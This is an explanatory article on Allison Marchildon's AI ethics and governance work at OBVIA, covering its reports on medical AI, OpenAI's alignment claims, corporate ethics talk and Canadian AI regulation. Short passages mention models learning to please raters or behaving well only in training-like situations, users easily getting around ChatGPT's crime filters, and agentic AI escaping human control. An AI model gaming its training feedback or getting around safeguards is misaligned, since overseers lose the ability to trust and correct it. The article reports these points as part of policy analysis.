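# Allison Marchildon's research at OBVIA on the societal impacts of AI

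## OBVIA, its ethics axis and Marchildon's role

Allison Marchildon is a professor of applied ethics at the Université de Sherbrooke who studies the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). From 2019 to 2025, Marchildon co-led the research theme on ethics, governance and democracy at OBVIA, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies. OBVIA is a network of researchers in Quebec universities and colleges. The province's public research funder, the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), funds it. Much of Marchildon's work on AI is collaborative, including a January 2024 OBVIA report on generative AI and a series of projects with Quebec's public bodies.

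Applied ethics is the branch of ethics that deals with practical questions in fields such as medicine, business or technology. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images or sound. General-purpose AI can be used for many tasks beyond those its developers specifically had in mind. A large language model like the one behind ChatGPT is usually both, while a program that can only generate pictures is generative but not general-purpose.

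### From fair trade to AI

Marchildon came to AI from research on the ethical commitments of companies and markets. A biographical page for a February 2025 event, *Allison Marchildon*, lists Marchildon as full professor and head of the applied ethics programs at Sherbrooke, with fair trade as the main research subject. Marchildon did fieldwork in Guatemala, Ecuador, Peru and France on how organisations govern fair trade and whether this gives small-scale producers more power. A 2019 article in the journal *Éthique publique* places fair-trade certification "entre contrôle et capacitation", between control and empowerment. A 2016 article concerns corporate social responsibility, the social and environmental commitments that companies make beyond what the law requires. The question in its title is whether this is responsibility or power, since a company that takes charge of a public problem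 also helps to define the problem and its solutions. Marchildon's work on AI returns to both concerns.

### A network on a single public grant

In May 2018 Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, and the province's three research funds launched a call for proposals. Université Laval, in Quebec City, responded with partner universities and colleges. On 3 December 2018 Université Laval (2018) announced a grant of $7.5 million over five years for the new observatory. The project then had nearly 160 researchers, according to Université Laval's *Phare de réflexion sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018).

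The network has grown a good deal since. OBVIA's *Our mission* gives 2019 as the founding year and lists 23 member institutions, about half of them colleges and the rest universities and university-level schools. The FRQ renewed the mandate in 2023, and OBVIA puts the second grant, for 2023 to 2028, at $15 million, twice the first. OBVIA's home page lists "over 240 researchers", while Université Laval's *Une exposition pour réfléchir aux impacts de l'intelligence artificielle au quotidien* (2025) gives nearly 300. The two counts may not cover the same people, since the network has four classes of member.

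Under its *Règles de régie interne* (2024), the internal rules its steering committee approved that November, OBVIA is an association within the meaning of Quebec's Civil Code. It is not a legal person. Université Laval manages the grant and accounts for it to the funder, and the grant letter prevails wherever it conflicts with the rules. If the grant ends, the association must stop using its name unless Laval agrees otherwise in writing. OBVIA describes its research as independent and is not a government department, but its existence depends on a public funder renewing the grant every five years.

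Seven axes, or research themes, organise most of the work:

- arts, media and cultural diversity
- digital sobriety (restraint in the use of digital technology) and socio-ecological transition
- ethics, governance and democracy
- education and empowerment
- Industry 4.0, work and employment
- law, cyberjustice and cybersecurity
- sustainable health

Two unpaid co-leads run each axis. The steering committee appoints them to renewable three-year terms after a call for applications. Co-leads set the axis's program with its researchers, coordinate its activities and report on them. They may also seek outside funding.

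The co-leads also sit on OBVIA's scientific committee, with the executive director, the director of research, a college researcher and a student. The committee meets at least twice a year. It defines the network's scientific strategy, checks that the axes follow it, and decides on funding programs after a separate program committee makes its recommendation. The rules exclude anyone whose main activity is research to develop AI or digital technology. An executive committee, made up of the executive director and seven scientific directors, meets monthly and has authority over strategic priorities and the funding of priority projects. A co-lead therefore helps shape what OBVIA studies but has limited executive power. These are the rules as revised in late 2024, which cover only the last months of Marchildon's term, and earlier versions may have differed.

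### Dates of the co-leadership, and funded projects

Marchildon shared the post with Bryn Williams-Jones, a bioethicist at the Université de Montréal. When OBVIA announced their successors, it thanked both for serving since its founding in 2019. The new co-leads were Emmanuelle Marceau, who teaches philosophy at the Cégep du Vieux Montréal and holds a post at the Université de Montréal's School of Public Health, and Hazar Haidar, an assistant professor at the Université du Québec à Rimouski.

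The announcement is undated, but it refers to the start of summer, and the year is almost certainly 2025. Williams-Jones's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) still listed the co-directorship in January 2025. OBVIA's *Status Report on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology* (2025), published in May, lists Marchildon and Williams-Jones as leads of the ethics axis. The next edition, OBVIA's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), lists Marceau and Haidar in their place.

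OBVIA also funds research projects through competitions. In the fifth round of one program, seven teams shared $837,000. No available source documents an OBVIA-funded project with Marchildon as a named investigator. The closest match is a February 2023 job notice in which OBVIA sought a graduate student to work on a framework for responsible AI in public administration. The notice presents the ethics axis as a whole, rather than an individual researcher, as the partner of Quebec's ministry for cybersecurity and digital technology.

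### The 2025 status report

OBVIA publishes an annual review of research on the societal impacts of AI. The first edition appeared on 13 June 2024 (Université Laval, *Naffi participates in the launch of the first edition*, 2024) and the second on 22 May 2025 (OBVIA, 2025). The press release for the second edition stresses that AI is developing faster than the law. It also warns that biased, faulty and opaque systems are eroding public trust, and describes education and training as essential for the whole population.

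Each axis contributed a chapter, for which its leads were responsible, and Lyse Langlois, OBVIA's executive director, was responsible for the whole. The ethics chapter covers recent research, then scientific debates, then questions for researchers. Neither the introduction nor the ethics chapter explains how the contributors searched for studies or chose which to include, so the ethics chapter is best read as a survey by specialists of what they consider important. A systematic review, with a stated search method and selection rules, would be stronger evidence of how common or serious each problem is.

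Marchildon, Williams-Jones and Aliya Affdal were responsible for the ethics chapter. Almost all of the chapter concerns healthcare, a narrower subject than the name of the axis suggests, and it does not mention elections or democratic institutions.

The chapter opens with bias, which can enter a medical AI system through its training data or its algorithm. A system trained on records that include few people from racialised communities or people with disabilities will reproduce the gaps and prejudices of past medical practice. An algorithm may give some variables more weight than others and so miss, for example, what is specific to women's health. The contributors cite research on cancer care in which biased tools could lead to wrong diagnoses and widen the differences between groups of patients. They also discuss "hallucinations", the false or nonsensical output that AI systems sometimes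 produce, and warn that in reproductive health such errors could feed deliberate campaigns to keep people away from abortion services.

The contributors then turn from wrong facts to wrong judgments with a thought experiment in which a hospital's clinical ethics committee consults an AI tool that its developers trained on moral theory, such as utilitarianism or the four classical principles of bioethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice). Even a tool that has learned the principles correctly may apply them too rigidly to a complicated case. And if the committee follows bad advice, it is unclear whether the person or the machine is at fault. The contributors conclude that humans must always take part in the decision. This only partly addresses their worry, because a clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad is a weak safeguard.

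The chapter's main example on patient data is software that transcribes or hosts medical consultations. The company behind it could sell clinical data to a buyer who matches them with pharmaceutical marketing databases, and the tool could then nudge the doctor towards a particular drug. The patient would lose confidentiality and the doctor some independence of judgment, perhaps without either noticing. The contributors describe this as a serious breach but cite no documented case, so it is only a plausible risk. They conclude that patients and professionals should know the purposes for which companies use health data and be able to refuse, but that consent alone cannot protect them and regulators need stronger oversight of the systems themselves.

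The most distinctive part of the chapter concerns ethical principles, which governments, ethics committees and academics produced in great numbers over the previous decade. In Britain, the health department's principles require commercial agreements over health data to be transparent and not to undermine public trust. France set up a Health Data Hub to open health data to research, on the condition that AI projects meet standards for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable data. The contributors do not reject such efforts, but they see two difficulties. First, a general principle does not specify what a hospital should do at each stage, from the design of a system to its use on a ward. Second, and more fundamentally, some of the principles may be the wrong ones. Autonomy, a central idea of bioethics, usually means an individual's freedom to choose. Some scholars they cite object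 that this definition overlooks harms rooted in colonisation, which fall on people who are already marginalised. Those scholars propose relational autonomy, an idea from feminist philosophy and the African tradition of Ubuntu ethics that treats a person's capacity to choose as dependent on relations with others.

The contributors propose working from cases upwards by training the people who will meet the problems, gathering evidence on how AI behaves in particular healthcare settings, and building ethical tools from that evidence. They are also wary of treating AI as the answer to problems that are not technical. Where patients and doctors have too little time together, paying doctors for longer consultations may do more good than a chatbot, which may hide the shortage that caused the problem. Many AI systems also give results that nobody can explain, and professionals hesitate to trust a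 tool that they can neither question nor explain to a patient. The contributors think that calling such a system "responsible AI" or "trusted AI" does not resolve the problem of trust. They want governance that includes everyone concerned, beginning with professionals and patients.

All this amounts to advice, but the chapter doesn't list recommendations. It closes with six open questions, which also serve as its account of the gaps in research. The first two are how policymakers can limit the risks of medical AI while keeping its benefits, and how to make sure that systems are thoroughly analyzed for risk and then changed in response. The next three are which principles and safeguards healthcare needs, how to put them into practice, and whether doing so would be enough. The last is how to give patients and professionals a larger part in judging whether a system is relevant and acceptable.

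The contributors' doubt about whether principles are enough is unusual in a chapter on ethics. They want stronger regulatory oversight, but they also want to avoid "overly rigid approaches" and prefer collaborative governance that can adapt as the technology changes. They do not say which duties should be legally binding and which should stay flexible. The leads of the report's law axis, Vincent Gautrais, Anne-Sophie Hulin and Sébastien Gambs, are much blunter. They complain that some recent ethical frameworks in Quebec are so soft that observers have read them as a refusal to legislate, and they call for government action. In the introduction, Langlois accepts that ethical frameworks can guide practice where no law exists, but warns that they may become cosmetic without training and accountability. The ethics chapter's case for flexibility is reasonable for clinical judgment, since patients'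 circumstances vary, but weaker for the sale of patient data, where a plain prohibition would be easier to enforce.

Affdal, Haidar and Marceau were responsible for the ethics chapter of the 2026 edition. The edition moves from healthcare to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited human supervision. Its main concerns are loss of human control and misalignment, a mismatch between a system's goals and human values. One of its closing questions is whether to consider moratoria, or capability thresholds beyond which nobody should develop or deploy certain kinds of agentic AI.

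## The 2024 report on generative AI: who decides what AI is aligned with

Just over a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Marchildon, Boine and colleagues (2024) set out what they saw as the main problems with generative AI, and some ways to respond, in *Un an après l'arrivée de ChatGPT*. Their most distinctive argument is about alignment, which usually means making an AI system act in line with chosen human values and goals. They ask who chooses those values, and they apply the term "alignment" to the companies that sell AI as well as to the systems.

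### Authors, purpose and scope

According to FRQ's *L'IA générative, un an après l'arrivée de chatGPT* (2023), OBVIA had scheduled an event for 29 November 2023 with almost the same title as the report. The report followed in January 2024, with Marchildon as the first of eleven authors. The others work in philosophy, law, management, psychology and industrial relations, and one was scientist in residence at Quebec's ministry for cybersecurity and digital technology. No section is individually signed, so the argument is the whole group's, although one part is based on Marchildon's earlier articles.

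The group set out to place generative AI in historical context, identify the issues common to its various uses, and sketch courses of action. They reviewed academic studies, press reports and company statements and collected no new data. They cover copyright, bias, disinformation and environmental costs fairly quickly, then spend longer on work, education and how companies sell the technology. The last part contains seven proposals, ranging from binding law to citizen participation.

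On work, Marchildon and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI could take over up to a quarter of current tasks, or the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. That figure measures what companies could automate and is not a forecast of layoffs. They are at least as worried about people who keep their jobs. A professional who hands tasks to an assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot may stop checking its work and slowly lose the skill to do so, while remaining liable for the errors. On education, they cite a KPMG survey in which 52% of Canadian students aged 18 and over had used generative AI for their assignments, although 60% considered it plagiarism or cheating. Software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable and tends to flag students who write in a second language, so schools were moving from punishment towards prevention. Few studies had tested whether generative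 AI tools help anyone learn. Use at work has grown since the report. *Plus de la moitié des internautes du Québec utilisent un outil d'intelligence* (ULaval nouvelles, 2026) reports that 46% of Quebec users of generative AI said they used it at work, up from 41% a year earlier.

### Commercial interests at OpenAI

The report's argument about alignment starts with the cost of developing large models, which is so high that only a few companies can compete. These companies tend to buy smaller firms as soon as the firms' technology looks marketable, and the researchers and founders who sell must often give up some of their original aims. Marchildon and colleagues add that Canadian researchers make most of the country's AI innovations, but foreign companies, mainly Microsoft and IBM, own most of the patents. They conclude that the AI industry is as competitive and concentrated as other sectors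 of the economy, despite its leaders' statements about serving humanity.

The report's main case is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit. Microsoft later invested about $13 billion and reportedly held 49% of the subsidiary. The authors doubt that OpenAI could keep to its mission with such a partner. Microsoft had disbanded its "ethics and society" team, whose job was to anticipate the effects of new products, while its managers were pressing to get AI applications to market. Microsoft was also selling Copilot as just an assistant that leaves the professional in command. In the authors' view, the copilot metaphor hides how much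 of the professional's thinking the software would replace.

The report then describes how OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board's official reason was a lack of transparency, but several observers saw a deeper conflict between Altman, who wanted to reach general AI quickly, and the board, which wanted to proceed carefully. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly disapproved and said the board should have consulted Microsoft. Altman returned within days, most of the directors behind the dismissal left, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat on the board.

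This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. The report does not identify any decision about ChatGPT's values or safeguards that Microsoft imposed, and the board dismissed Altman without asking OpenAI's largest investor. The aftermath supports the report's argument better, because most of the directors who used the nonprofit's authority to dismiss him then lost their seats. In October 2025 OpenAI converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the nonprofit still controls. Microsoft's share fell to about 27%. This smaller stake weakens the claim about Microsoft, but not the broader claim about dependence on private capital.

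Market concentration makes the question of values more pressing. ULaval nouvelles reports that 84% of Quebec's generative AI users use ChatGPT, compared with 29% for Copilot and 22% for Google's Gemini. OpenAI's decisions about what its chatbot will and will not say therefore affect most of the province's generative AI users.

### Public charters as a yardstick

OpenAI had spent a year telling the public how much alignment mattered, but Marchildon and colleagues find the company evasive about which values it meant, who had chosen them and how it checked that its models respected them. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training then favours the kinds they prefer. They point out that under this method OpenAI alone decides what content is acceptable. They consider this an ethical problem because the limits of the acceptable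 are a matter for democratic debate, which should include the people who will live with the systems.

They also argue that OpenAI did not need to start from nothing. Over the previous decade, governments and other bodies had published many charters on AI ethics. Some drew on public consultation, including the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence (2018). The authors accept that the charters have blind spots, and that their effect is limited because they are voluntary. But the charters state values from the standpoint of people other than the developers, and the authors think any developer who takes alignment seriously should use them as a guide.

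This is more convincing as a point about legitimacy than as practical guidance. A principle such as "well-being" doesn't settle whether a chatbot should answer a particular medical question, so someone must still turn it into a rule. Marchildon and Williams-Jones raised a similar doubt about general principles in OBVIA's 2025 status report. OpenAI has since published the Model Spec (May 2024), which describes how its models should behave. In 2025 it surveyed about a thousand people on these rules and changed some of them. The public can now read and criticise the rules, which answers part of the complaint, but the company still decides which criticisms to accept.

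Marchildon and colleagues then take an unusual step. They set the models aside and measure OpenAI's own conduct against four values from the charters.

The first is democratic participation. The Montreal Declaration requires AI systems to be open to democratic scrutiny, debate and control. OpenAI chose its direction in private and asked the public to trust its intentions. The report does not claim that OpenAI had ever endorsed the Declaration, so it is criticizing the company by an outside standard.

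The 2024 report compares OpenAI's transparency with the company's early promises. OpenAI once favoured sharing its code, partly so that many people could think through the possible harms, but it kept GPT-4 closed, and its leaders came to call the earlier openness a mistake. The report also cites a 2023 index by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues that, according to the report, gave OpenAI 47% for transparency. That score is low, but Bommasani's team found serious gaps at all the leading companies.

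The charge is complicated because transparency can conflict with prudence: anyone who can download a powerful model can also remove its safeguards. The report calls for both values without discussing how to trade one against the other. OpenAI had also disclosed more than the report's account of its conduct suggests. Elsewhere, the report cites the company's "system card" for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, and a *Financial Times* article on the experts OpenAI hired to "break" ChatGPT, but it uses neither in its assessment of the company's openness. It would be fairer to say that OpenAI disclosed some of its safety testing and very little about how it chose its values.

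OpenAI's best defence was on the value of prudence. Altman argued in March 2023 that a company cannot find every problem in the laboratory, so it has to release products, learn from users and, in his words, "make our mistakes while the stakes are low". Marchildon and colleagues reply that although nobody can foresee every effect of an invention, a company must still anticipate enough to make it safe. They cite the OECD's safety principle, which requires AI systems to work properly in normal use, foreseeable use and misuse. They add that many observers saw the public as guinea pigs in an experiment whose consequences hardly anyone had assessed.

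The report's history of ChatGPT supports both Altman's position and its own. ChatGPT's designers expected people to ask for stories and poems. Users treated it as a search engine instead, so OpenAI had to work on its accuracy and connect it to the internet. Altman could say that only release revealed this. One could reply, in the report's defence, that OpenAI should have expected people to put factual questions to a machine that answers in confident prose. Elsewhere, the report concedes that testing a general-purpose system in every possible context is impossible, which puts it closer to Altman's position than its tone implies.

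The main disagreement is about how serious and reversible the mistakes would be. If they are small and reversible, early release is a sensible way to learn. The report says that some effects on work and learning may be irreversible, in which case a company cannot count on correcting them later. Altman's argument also doesn't justify involving the whole public in the first test. A limited release to informed volunteers would have taught OpenAI less but exposed far fewer people.

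Marchildon and colleagues contrast OpenAI with its rival Anthropic to show that a slower course was possible. They credit Anthropic with choosing not to accelerate the global AI race while the risks were so uncertain. The contrast was already dated when they published it, because Anthropic had released its own model, Claude, in March 2023 and was competing with OpenAI for customers. A page earlier, they had also named Anthropic among the companies with serious gaps in transparency. At most, the example shows that a company can delay a launch for a short time.

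The last value is well-being. OpenAI promises benefits for all, but the authors see little protection for people who lose their jobs or whose working conditions get worse. They also point to workers in Kenya who labelled violent, sexual and hateful material for very low pay, at serious risk of trauma, so that ChatGPT would produce less of it. Making the model's answers more acceptable harmed these workers, which shows that a company can improve a model's behaviour by means that breach the values it claims to serve.

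The 2024 report concludes that alignment has two senses. In the usual sense, a system is aligned if its behaviour matches the chosen values. In the wider sense, the company must also respect those values when it develops, tests and sells the system. A polite and careful chatbot would be aligned in the usual sense even if its maker had exploited workers to build it. The wider sense is useful because it covers such conduct, but using one word for both can obscure the fact that faults in a model and faults in a company need different remedies. For example, labour law can protect the workers in Kenya, but it cannot stop a model from giving dangerous advice.

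### The illusion of virtue

Marchildon and colleagues explain why companies talk so much about ethics if they fall so far short of public values. Twenty years earlier, firms in genetic engineering and nanotechnology had resisted the idea that they owed society anything beyond the usual duties of a business. AI companies adopted the language of responsibility from the start because they understood that they could not sell their products without it.

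The "illusion of virtue" then develops in stages. A company speaks often about ethics, social responsibility and the common good, which makes it seem moral. The public and politicians therefore like it better and may regard it as more legitimate. Because people watch a company less closely when they trust it, the company gains more freedom in what it sells, how it behaves and how it deals with regulators. The authors find this added power especially troubling when the company's practices do not match its words.

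The illusion of virtue is related to ethics washing, the use of ethical language as a façade in place of responsible practice. The report discusses façade talk among its proposals, citing the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The illusion of virtue differs from ethics washing in that it describes an effect on other people rather than a company's conduct. Even a sincere company can produce this effect, since its good intentions may also persuade people to stop checking what it does. Proof that Altman was sincere would therefore not resolve the concern raised in the report.

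The report traces this passage to two earlier articles by its first author. *Corporate responsibility or corporate power?* (Marchildon, 2016) draws on empirical work in bio-engineering to question corporate social responsibility, which many people present as the acceptable way to deal with the social and environmental problems that business creates. Marchildon argues that it gives corporations a say over public problems and their solutions, which may secure their power instead of offsetting it. This influence also conflicts with how most of the people and groups concerned think society should divide power and responsibility. The second article, *Le pouvoir de déployer la compétence éthique* ("the power to deploy ethical competence"), appeared in the journal *Éthique publique* in 2017. Ethical competence is the ability to notice an ethical problem, reason about it with others and act on the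 result.

The 2016 argument fits OpenAI closely. The company announced an "alignment problem", explained what it consists of and offered its own methods as the answer, thereby defining both a public problem and its solution. Altman's public statements followed this pattern. Altman expressed concern that other developers would not adopt safety limits like OpenAI's, which presented OpenAI as the responsible choice. Before the US Congress, Altman invited regulation, provided that it did not constrain innovation. Marchildon and colleagues want the public to respond to such statements by asking whether users can easily get around the safeguards, whether the safeguards are really stricter than those of competitors, and whether the company has published enough for outsiders to judge. They also borrow a test from the political scientist David Vogel, for whom a responsible company supports stricter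 laws for its industry even at the expense of its own profits. In their view, AI companies failed that test when they lobbied during the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act.

The report offers the least support for its claim that ethical talk builds trust and that this trust weakens scrutiny. It says that numerous studies over two decades support its warning, but cites only Marchildon's two articles for this passage. It offers no survey or experiment showing that people watch an AI company less closely after hearing it talk about ethics. The events of 2023 do not clearly fit the claim either. The report itself notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, had opened an investigation into OpenAI, and that writers had sued the company over copyright. Scrutiny might have been even stronger without the ethical talk, but the report gives no way to tell.

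Later, the report describes nearly the opposite effect, in which empty ethical statements have produced a movement of scepticism about AI ethics and can damage trust in the technology and the experts behind it. The two claims are compatible if the effects occur at different times or in different groups, for example if politicians are reassured at first and specialists grow suspicious later. The report does not make this connection. The distinction matters in practice because the remedy for too much trust is closer scrutiny, while people who no longer believe any ethical commitment need proof that some are real.

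Marchildon and colleagues' practical conclusion depends less on the psychology than on the company's incentives. If profit can lead a company to depart from its promises, outsiders need a way to check those promises whether or not they trust the company. The researchers therefore consider self-regulation insufficient, even for a small firm with a social mission, and call for demanding rules, certification and other outside controls.

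### Choosing values and instilling them

Most of the argument concerns who should choose the values. Settling that would still leave the technical problem of getting a large language model to follow them. Developers reward some answers over others during training and hope that the model generalises as intended, rather than writing values into it like rules in an ordinary program. The model may instead learn to give answers that its raters like, or behave well only in situations that resemble its training.

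The report contains an example of this, though it is used there for another purpose. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help users commit crimes. OpenAI shared this view and added filters, but users easily got around them and obtained criminal instructions. Public consultation was not needed to establish the value and would not have fixed the filters.

Marchildon and colleagues call alignment an arduous task and want it at the centre of work on AI safety. They propose helping developers who lack ethical skills to take account of society's needs and expectations. This would help developers choose better goals, but they would still need technical methods to train models to pursue those goals and tests of how the finished models behave.

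## The report's legal proposals and Canada's federal AI policy

Marchildon and colleagues conclude in the 2024 report that AI companies should not supervise themselves, and they end it with seven proposals, grouped by function. Three concern control, meaning limits on what companies may do and penalties for exceeding them. The other four concern *capacitation*, or building people's capacity to judge AI for themselves, through ethical inquiry in organisations and public participation. Marchildon had used both terms in the title of the 2019 article on fair-trade certification.

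The authors want both because they doubt that any single measure could meet such varied needs. A fine may stop a company from selling an unsafe product, but it will not help a school decide whether a safe one is useful to its pupils. Even a well-informed public cannot inspect a model that its developer keeps closed. The authors classify measures by function rather than legal force, so they count certification as control even where it is voluntary, because an outsider checks the company's work.

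### AIDA as the authors found it

The control proposals respond largely to Bill C-27, a federal bill that Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, tabled on 16 June 2022. It combined a new consumer privacy law, a tribunal for privacy cases and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA covered only the private sector, not government departments. A company had to decide for itself whether its system was "high-impact". If it was, the company had to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that its measures worked, and publish a description of what the system did. A minister who suspected a breach could demand documents, order an independent audit or stop the system's use.

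The original bill did not define "high-impact". The government planned to define the term later by regulation, so that the law could keep up with the technology, but industry and civil society both complained that nobody could tell which systems the bill covered. Marchildon and colleagues found the bill's notions of harm and bias equally vague. The bill also had no specific rules for generative AI, since ChatGPT appeared five months after Champagne tabled it.

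In late 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that listed seven high-impact areas: employment, access to services, biometric data, moderation of online platforms, health, court and administrative proceedings, and policing. He also promised duties for general-purpose AI. Marchildon and colleagues credited the government with noticing the problem but expected the amendments to fall short. A list of uses works poorly for a model that can be used both to draft letters and to screen job applicants.

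Their sharpest criticism is that the proposed AI and Data Commissioner would have been too close to the industry minister and the ministry, which also promotes the AI industry. The bill did not specify the commissioner's resources or give the commissioner any power to impose penalties. AIDA let the cabinet create administrative penalties by regulation, but that left the most important enforcement tool to a future decision.

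### Three proposals for control

The authors connect proposal 1 to the weak commissioner explicitly. The other pairings below follow from the content of the proposals.

| Feature of AIDA | Response in the 2024 report |
|---|---|
| Commissioner close to the industry ministry, with no power to penalise | Proposal 1: a more independent authority with administrative penalties |
| No specific rules for general-purpose AI at first | Proposal 1: separate rules for general-purpose AI and foundation models |
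| Definitions left to later regulation | Proposal 2: constant adjustment of the rules, with wide consultation |
| Companies classify their own systems, and audits follow only from suspicion | Proposals 1 and 3: compulsory outside audits and public accountability |
| Private sector only | No direct response in proposals 1 to 3 |

Proposal 1 calls for binding measures against risks to safety, health and fundamental rights. The authors want courts to impose civil and criminal penalties, and regulators to issue fines that don't require a court case, which they consider easier to apply. Foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, would have their own rules. Independent auditors would check compliance as soon as a model reached the market, before other companies adapted it for thousands of uses. The authors also ask for stronger copyright and privacy law,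 and for compatible federal, provincial and foreign rules.

Proposal 2 concerns the institutions that would apply such rules. The proposal would build on existing Quebec bodies, such as those for privacy, human rights and consumer protection, and add a forum where citizens and people from several disciplines could coordinate and make decisions. It also suggests exploring "reflexive" laws, which the people subject to them help to write. This could produce rules that fit the technology, but those subject to AI rules are mostly AI companies, and Marchildon herself warned, in the work on corporate responsibility, that companies gain power when they help to define a public problem. The report asks for a wide range of participants but does not explain how citizens' groups could match the influence of firms with far more money and technical knowledge.

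Proposal 3 focuses on companies rather than the technology. In the authors' view, companies have almost complete freedom to release products whose effects are unknown. The proposal would require them to undergo audits and account for their conduct, and would let authorities apply penalties quickly. Certification and standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the Standards Council of Canada would supplement the law.

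The report leaves the audit vague. It does not specify what an auditor would test, who would accredit auditors or what result would keep a model off the market. It calls for developers to pay, which is fair, but an auditor who depends on a developer for fees has a reason to be lenient. The report also observes that nobody can test a general-purpose system in every context, so an audit could check for known dangers and examine a company's procedures, but it could not certify that a model is safe in every use.

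### The end of AIDA and the case against binding rules

AIDA never became law. Bill C-27 was still before a House of Commons committee on 6 January 2025, when the Governor General prorogued Parliament at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. Unfinished government bills die when Parliament is prorogued. The next prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025. In June, Solomon said that Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation, and that constraints were hard to impose when neither the United States nor China wanted them.

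In September 2023 the government published a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, rejected even that, writing that Canada needed "more builders" rather than "more referees".

One argument against binding rules is that compliance takes lawyers and paperwork, which a start-up can afford less easily than Microsoft can. Legislation is also slow, and AI may have changed by the time it takes effect. Marchildon and colleagues themselves give the example of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission designed its 2021 proposal mainly around systems with a stated purpose, and legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT arrived. Strict Canadian rules could also drive investment to the United States or provoke the US government. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Donald Trump broke off trade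 talks over it.

Marchildon and colleagues argue from OpenAI's history that self-regulation fails when promises conflict with profit. A voluntary code gives outsiders no right to the access they need to check those promises. Court action after the damage is done is too slow and cumbersome to make up for this.

The objection about cost is stronger against a broad law like AIDA than against audits of foundation models, since the companies that build the largest models can pay for them. But audits could become one more barrier to smaller rivals and worsen the concentration that the authors deplore. Requiring audits only above a threshold of computing power would reduce this problem, and European legislators were discussing such a threshold when the 2024 report appeared. To address the objection about speed, Parliament could set the essentials in law, such as who must undergo an audit and who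 may impose a fine, and let a regulator update the technical details, whereas AIDA left too many of the essentials for later.

The American objection is the hardest to answer. Most of the companies concerned are American, and the report's call for compatible national laws does not settle what Canada should do if its largest trading partner declines to regulate. Canada could still set conditions for selling in its market, but some products might then arrive late or not at all.

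### OBVIA's advice to the 2025 consultation

In October 2025 the federal government consulted the public on a new AI strategy. OBVIA responded with a submission, *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (Saba and Langlois, 2025). Tania Saba, a professor of industrial relations at the Université de Montréal, directs equity, diversity and inclusion at OBVIA, and Lyse Langlois is its executive director. Félix-Arnaud Morin-Bertrand did the research and drafting. Langlois and Morin-Bertrand were among the 2024 report's eleven authors. Marchildon did not co-write the submission.

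Saba and Langlois start from a different concern, that Canada is strong in AI research but slow to use the results. Only 12.2% of businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2025. Saba and Langlois list legal uncertainty among the obstacles for small firms, alongside cost, weak leadership and outdated computer systems. Clear rules would remove some of that uncertainty, which complicates the argument that regulation holds back adoption. Lack of trust is another obstacle. They cite a finding that only 40% of Canadians think AI products do more good than harm, compared with 83% of people in China, and they argue that trust comes from strict governance rather than better publicity.

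Their seven recommendations to the government are:

- to bring the social sciences into AI governance
- to invest in workers' skills, including critical and ethical judgment
- to measure and reduce AI's environmental impact, and apply environmental criteria to public funding and purchasing
- to base ethical governance on citizen participation and align it with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics
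- to protect Canadian culture and media, including Indigenous knowledge and creators' copyright
- to protect data and make public digital projects transparent
- to make Canada a leader in disclosure standards for trustworthy AI

The submission repeats much of the 2024 report's program for building capacity, including public participation, training and practical ethics tools. Saba and Langlois also share some of the report's aims for control. They want stronger regulation of AI-generated information, ways to trace it, and mechanisms to hold accountable those who produce and spread it.

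However, they are much milder on the central question of control. They recommend combining legislation with voluntary initiatives, depending on how automated a system is and how large its effects are. They do not ask for an independent AI regulator with the power to fine, or for compulsory outside audits of foundation models. They do describe OBVIA research on how voluntary standards could develop into regulation, so they treat voluntary measures partly as a step towards law. Marchildon and colleagues wanted the law quickly because they did not trust companies in the meantime.

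The difference may be partly because OBVIA chose to answer the consultation on two themes, safe adoption and public trust, that do not call for a detailed plan for a regulator. The submission does not cite the 2024 report or any work Marchildon signed individually, but it cites OBVIA's 2025 status report, whose ethics chapter she co-led. It also credits the ethics axis with a grid that helps design teams identify ethical problems.

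### A strategy and two bills

Carney launched the AI for All strategy on 4 June 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), it aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 and create 250,000 jobs in five years. Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, found few details on new privacy rules. The government promised to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute's capacity to evaluate models and publish transparent results. Public evaluators would not depend on developers for fees, an advantage over the audits in the 2024 report. But the government's promise is weaker than a legal duty on companies to submit their models for evaluation.

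Within days, on 10 June, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers AI chatbots as well as social media. In its explanation of the bill, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the government writes that voluntary action "has not kept pace with the scale, speed, and severity of online harms". This is close to the 2024 report's view of self-regulation.

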